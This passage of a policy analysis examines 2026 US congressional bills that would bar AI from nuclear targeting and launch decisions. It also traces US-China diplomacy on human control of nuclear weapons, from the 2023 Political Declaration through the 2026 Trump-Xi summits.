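In early June 2026 several Democratic senators introduced bills on military AI. The bills were partly a response to a dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies that had limited how their models could be used. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), the office of Senator Chris Coons accuses the Pentagon of trying to blacklist such companies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the resulting Senate language to the dispute over Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

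Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to launch or detonate one. Because the ban on target selection is not limited to autonomous weapons, it seems to cover software that drafts a target list for a person to approve, which the 2023 bill allowed. The ban is therefore at odds with section 1638, where Congress welcomed AI in planning. AI that warns of a specific, credible threat to personnel or bases would remain legal.

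Gillibrand's bill also addresses automation bias more directly than the others. For each high-consequence use of AI, the Pentagon would have to identify an accountable human decision-maker. That person would need training in how the system fails, the practical ability to override it and, as far as technically feasible, enough information to understand the basis of its important outputs. Petrov had something like this in 1983, unlike a president reading a warning summary. The feasibility qualification is significant because AI models are so opaque.

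The bill's drafting is inconsistent on AI for nuclear targeting and launch. It lists these among the high-consequence uses that need written approval from a very senior official and, normally, 15 days' notice to Congress, but a later section bans them outright. The ban would presumably prevail because it makes no exception for approved systems.

On 8 June Coons, of Delaware, and Jack Reed, of Rhode Island, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Coons is the senior Democrat on defence spending, and Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Their bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI, subject to rigorous human oversight, but would bar the secretary of defense from using either "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon". The bill exempts several kinds of weapon from its review process,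 but not from the nuclear ban. The secretary could depart from the ban only if another statute allowed it. This exception adds little, since Congress can always change its own laws, and it gives the president no power to waive the ban.

Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA. The draft largely follows the Coons–Reed text, which the Republican majority accepted into the base bill, according to the Arms Control Association. The ban now covers a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting.

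The committee's draft focuses on the decision to launch, which resolves two cases that the 2023 bill left doubtful. A machine like Perimeter would be illegal because it would decide when to launch, even though its targets were set in advance. This would be true even if the machine followed simple rules, because the draft covers autonomy as well as AI. A program that made the decision and sent a valid order to human crews would also be illegal.

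The draft is weaker on the steps before and after the decision. If software recommends a launch and the president agrees within a minute, the president has still made the decision, at least on the natural reading. Congress would need clearer language to ban advisory tools, which the Pentagon wants and section 1638 encourages, though a lawyer might argue that using AI "for" a decision includes using it to advise. The ban also does not prevent AI from carrying out a launch once a person has ordered it. The ban in Gillibrand's bill names targeting and execution but not the decision, which only a general policy elsewhere in the bill protects. Together, the two clauses would cover most of the launch process except warning.

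### Where the fiscal year 2027 Act stands

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The bill includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona that would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer expect the provision to effectively override any attempt to remove human involvement when the Pentagon rewrites the directive under Trump's memorandum. Kelly still voted against the bill, citing its cost and the war with Iran.

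The House committee had approved its own version on 4 June, before the Senate panel acted, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Later that month Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina submitted an amendment covering any AI system or weapon that would enable the "autonomous or semiautonomous" use of a nuclear weapon (House Rules Committee, 2026). The word "semiautonomous" may make the amendment too broad. The Pentagon uses the term for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, which arguably includes the ballistic missiles the United States already has. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the House floor, so the submission alone is little evidence of how much support this one had.

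The House seems to have passed its bill on 22 July, judging by the entries in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up its own version, but the motion needed 60 votes and failed. Supporters were still trying to bring the Senate bill up two weeks later.

The Act was still unfinished when the watchdog group POGO (2026) called it "almost done" in September. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add limits on military AI to the text. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number. There appears to have been no final Act by early December 2026. Even if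 the Senate passes the ban, it cannot become law unless House negotiators accept it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that the bill expires, and section 1638 remains the law on the subject.

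## Human control of nuclear weapons in US–China talks, 2023 to 2026

Even a strict US ban would not stop other countries from automating their nuclear forces. The US government was already asking them for commitments when Markey and Lieu wrote their bill, which cites one result of that effort.

### The Political Declaration and the allied commitment

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon used similar wording in its posture review a few months later.

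On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in which it invited every country to adopt the same sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the sentence among the declaration's nonbinding guidelines, of which TribLive counted 12. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), experts at the Arms Control Association called the declaration a positive signal but an inadequate answer to the risks of autonomous weapons. Two months after the launch, the sponsors of the Block Nuclear Launch bill cited the declaration in their findings.

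By November 2023 the declaration had shrunk to "ten concrete measures", in the words of the U.S. State Department (2023), and no longer included the sentence on nuclear weapons. The summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) lists legal compliance, testing, staff training and the reduction of bias, but nothing on nuclear weapons. The cut probably made the text easier to endorse, because most of the endorsing states have no nuclear weapons and some may not have wanted to sign a sentence that treats nuclear use as a state's sovereign decision. Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) gives the number of endorsers as 32 on 1 November. The State Department counted 45 later that month, not including China.

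The bill's finding was therefore accurate in April 2023 but out of date by the end of the year. The American commitment still stood in the posture review and the allied paper, but the United States had stopped asking the declaration's signatories to make the same commitment.

### Biden and Xi: California, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California on 15 November 2023. Press reports before the meeting had said the two might pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but they announced only that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI.

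Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Earlier that month a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly invited China and Russia to match the allied commitment that only humans would decide on nuclear use. The Geneva meeting ended without a joint statement. American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on China's technology industry.

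In September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a nonbinding "blueprint for action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. The blueprint stressed human control and restored the principle of human involvement in nuclear use, which had been dropped from the Political Declaration. China and roughly 30 other countries did not sign, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*.

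After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry published the same commitment in nearly the same words. It was the first such statement by the two countries. Both governments also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

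The Lima sentence is narrower than the allied one because Biden and Xi mentioned only the *decision* to use nuclear weapons, whereas the allies had also promised human involvement in informing that decision and carrying it out. A machine that chose when to launch would break the Lima pledge, but software that detected an attack or passed a launch order to the missiles would not. This difference may explain why Xi agreed in Lima to something similar to what his government had declined to sign in Seoul, although China may also prefer to deal with Washington directly.

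The Lima sentence is broad in another respect. It does not mention AI, so it applies equally to an old-fashioned machine that follows fixed rules.

### The United Nations vote of 2025

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. Its supporters wanted the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of those systems. More than 110 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China seems to have abstained.

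Washington said it already met the resolution's central demand, which makes the American vote look odd, but it could support that principle and still object to the text. The resolution covered whole command systems, including the warning and communications software that the Pentagon wants to improve with AI, and non-nuclear states had drafted much of it. The vote is better evidence that nuclear powers dislike outside supervision of their command systems than that the United States had changed its mind about who decides on a launch. Still, it weakened Washington's position when asking other countries to make commitments.

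### The letter of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. China raised AI as a general topic, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no talks afterwards, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, CNAS urged him to begin by reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons, and then to move the subject to working-level talks between experts.

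China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) lists three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026, first in Beijing, then in Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting does not appear to have produced a new public pledge on nuclear command.

In a letter to Trump dated 15 September, which Lieu's office released the next day, Lieu and Markey asked him to raise the use of AI in "nuclear weapons launch systems" when he met Xi the following week. They wanted Xi to commit China to "the same principle that the United States already follows", IANS reported. They cited section 1638 of the 2025 defence act for that principle, and wrote that Trump's direct involvement was critical to keeping AI from causing a nuclear disaster, by accident or on purpose.

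In the letter, Lieu and Markey argued that China should follow this basic rule because the United States does. They did not accuse China of having handed launch decisions to a machine, and they gave no details of how Chinese launch systems work.

Lieu and Markey overstated the American position when they wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle of a human in the loop. Section 1638 only states a policy, and the phrase "human in the loop" comes from the Nuclear Posture Review, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly have asked what China was being invited to match.

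Less than two years earlier, in Lima, Xi had also affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Repeating that pledge would have been somewhat useful because it would have committed Trump to something Biden had agreed to. But the principle in the letter is broader than the one Xi accepted. Section 1638 also covers validating launch orders and the human actions needed to carry them out, so a Chinese promise on the same terms would have been new.

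The letter was one of several appeals. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called for a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of the most advanced AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats announced another appeal in a press release of 18 September, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

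### What the Washington summit produced

The week before Xi arrived, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that AI governance would probably be on the agenda and that each country saw the other as the problem.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. They launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

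Biden and Xi had announced roughly the same kind of forum for talks in California three years earlier. The summit does not appear to have produced the nuclear commitment that Lieu and Markey wanted.

The change of name could matter if the two governments write a rule on nuclear launch. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. A machine that launched missiles when its sensors detected an explosion would need very little intelligence, so a ban on autonomous "super intelligence" might not cover it.

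### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

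Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in those remarks, but his description covers a nuclear launch because that is a major military action. It also covers many actions that the Lima pledge left out, such as a large conventional missile strike. However, it sets a lower standard, because Biden and Xi had affirmed human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a human can be involved in an operation without controlling it. For example, an officer who armed a system like Perimeter would have been involved in whatever it launched later.

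The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same line and adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. Neither report mentions nuclear weapons or any military use of AI.

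Xinhua also presents the line about human control as Xi's own view of what the countries should do. The agreement it reports was to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". This does not contradict Bessent, and leaders often agree on more than their press offices publish. But after Lima each government published the commitment itself, so either could quote the other's words back to it. For Shenzhen, Beijing could plausibly say that it had promised only to keep AI in general under human control.

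Trump's own description was also vague. He said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### The declaration with Russia

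On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, separate from the understanding Bessent described. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points and does not mention AI. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

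The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The dialogue is newer, but the leaders gave no timetable for it. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Reuters that the reaffirmation was positive but "we need much more than rhetoric".

If the dialogue begins, it would be a natural place to discuss automated launch, because Russia would take part. Russia inherited Perimeter and does not appear to have made any pledge like the one in Lima.

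### How much the bill had to do with it

The bill and the diplomacy share a phrase, and the dates suggest that most of the influence ran from the diplomacy to the bill. The allied commitment, the posture review and the first Political Declaration all came before the bill was introduced in April 2023, and its sponsors cited the review and the declaration. When Biden obtained Xi's agreement in Lima, the bill had been stuck in committee for a year and a half and section 1638 was not yet law. The Biden administration was pursuing its own policy, which the National Security Commission had recommended in 2021.

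The evidence that the bill had some influence is stronger for 2026, though still weak. The bill led its sponsors to section 1638, which gave them a position in American law to cite in their letter. Nine days after the letter's date, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. But AI was already expected to be on the agenda, other members of Congress were asking for broader agreements, and what Bessent described in November differed greatly from the wording Lieu and Markey proposed. Nobody involved in the talks appears to have credited Lieu and Markey.

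### Why China is cautious

China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. China also has more to lose by describing its procedures in talks about command systems, because a smaller force depends more on an enemy's uncertainty about where the weapons are and how orders reach them.

Chinese officials also have reason to suspect American motives, since a proposal to limit military AI can look like another way to preserve American companies' lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said that the agreement on military use had nothing to do with competition, but he also said in the same interview that US AI companies needed to keep their lead.

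China would also rather discuss a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It has made this pledge since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers make it to one another. The United States has always kept the option of first use. If the danger lies in which country might start a nuclear war, requiring a human to make the decision does little to reassure China. Markey and Lieu have some sympathy with this view, since their other bill would forbid a president to strike first without authorisation from Congress.

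Finally, China may want AI that can tell real missiles from false alarms. The Pentagon believes that China is building the means to launch on warning of an attack, as the United States and Russia can. Such software would clearly be useful to a country with a new warning network and only minutes to act. The Lima pledge allows it, and a wider pledge modelled on the allied commitment would at least require a person to stay involved in its use.

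### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth having

Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but neither can establish whether a person or a program decides to launch. The software is inside a country's most secret network, and its owners could change it the day after an inspection. Showing the code to foreign inspectors would also teach them how to deceive or disable it. The National Security Commission still wanted a pledge, to reduce each side's fear of the other's automated systems.

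Another argument for a pledge is that it could help in a crisis. If American radars detect something ambiguous over the Pacific, a call to Beijing is useful only if someone there can explain it or stop it. A president who believes a machine controls the Chinese missiles has less reason to call and more reason to act first. Even if the president only half believes a pledge, it is better than having none. A pledge would also help officers on either side who wanted to oppose an automated system, because they could say their own leader had ruled it out.

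Critics can respond that each leader would be promising not to do something he had no wish to do. No president wants to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, and Xi, who chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, is unlikely to want a machine to take that power from him.

This is true, but it also makes the promise easier to believe, since neither side would gain much by breaking it. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, as the Soviet planners behind Perimeter did. A summit readout would not stop such a government from secretly automating retaliation.

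The more serious objection is that the Lima pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that informs it. Both leaders could keep the pledge and still act on a program's false warning, since automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, would affect a Chinese leader as much as an American one.

The working-level talks CNAS proposed could deal with some of this without inspections. Experts could agree on what counts as a decision, tell each other which warnings a person must check before they reach the leader, and arrange to report serious malfunctions. Each side could lie about all of it, but a detailed lie is harder to maintain than a vague assurance. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
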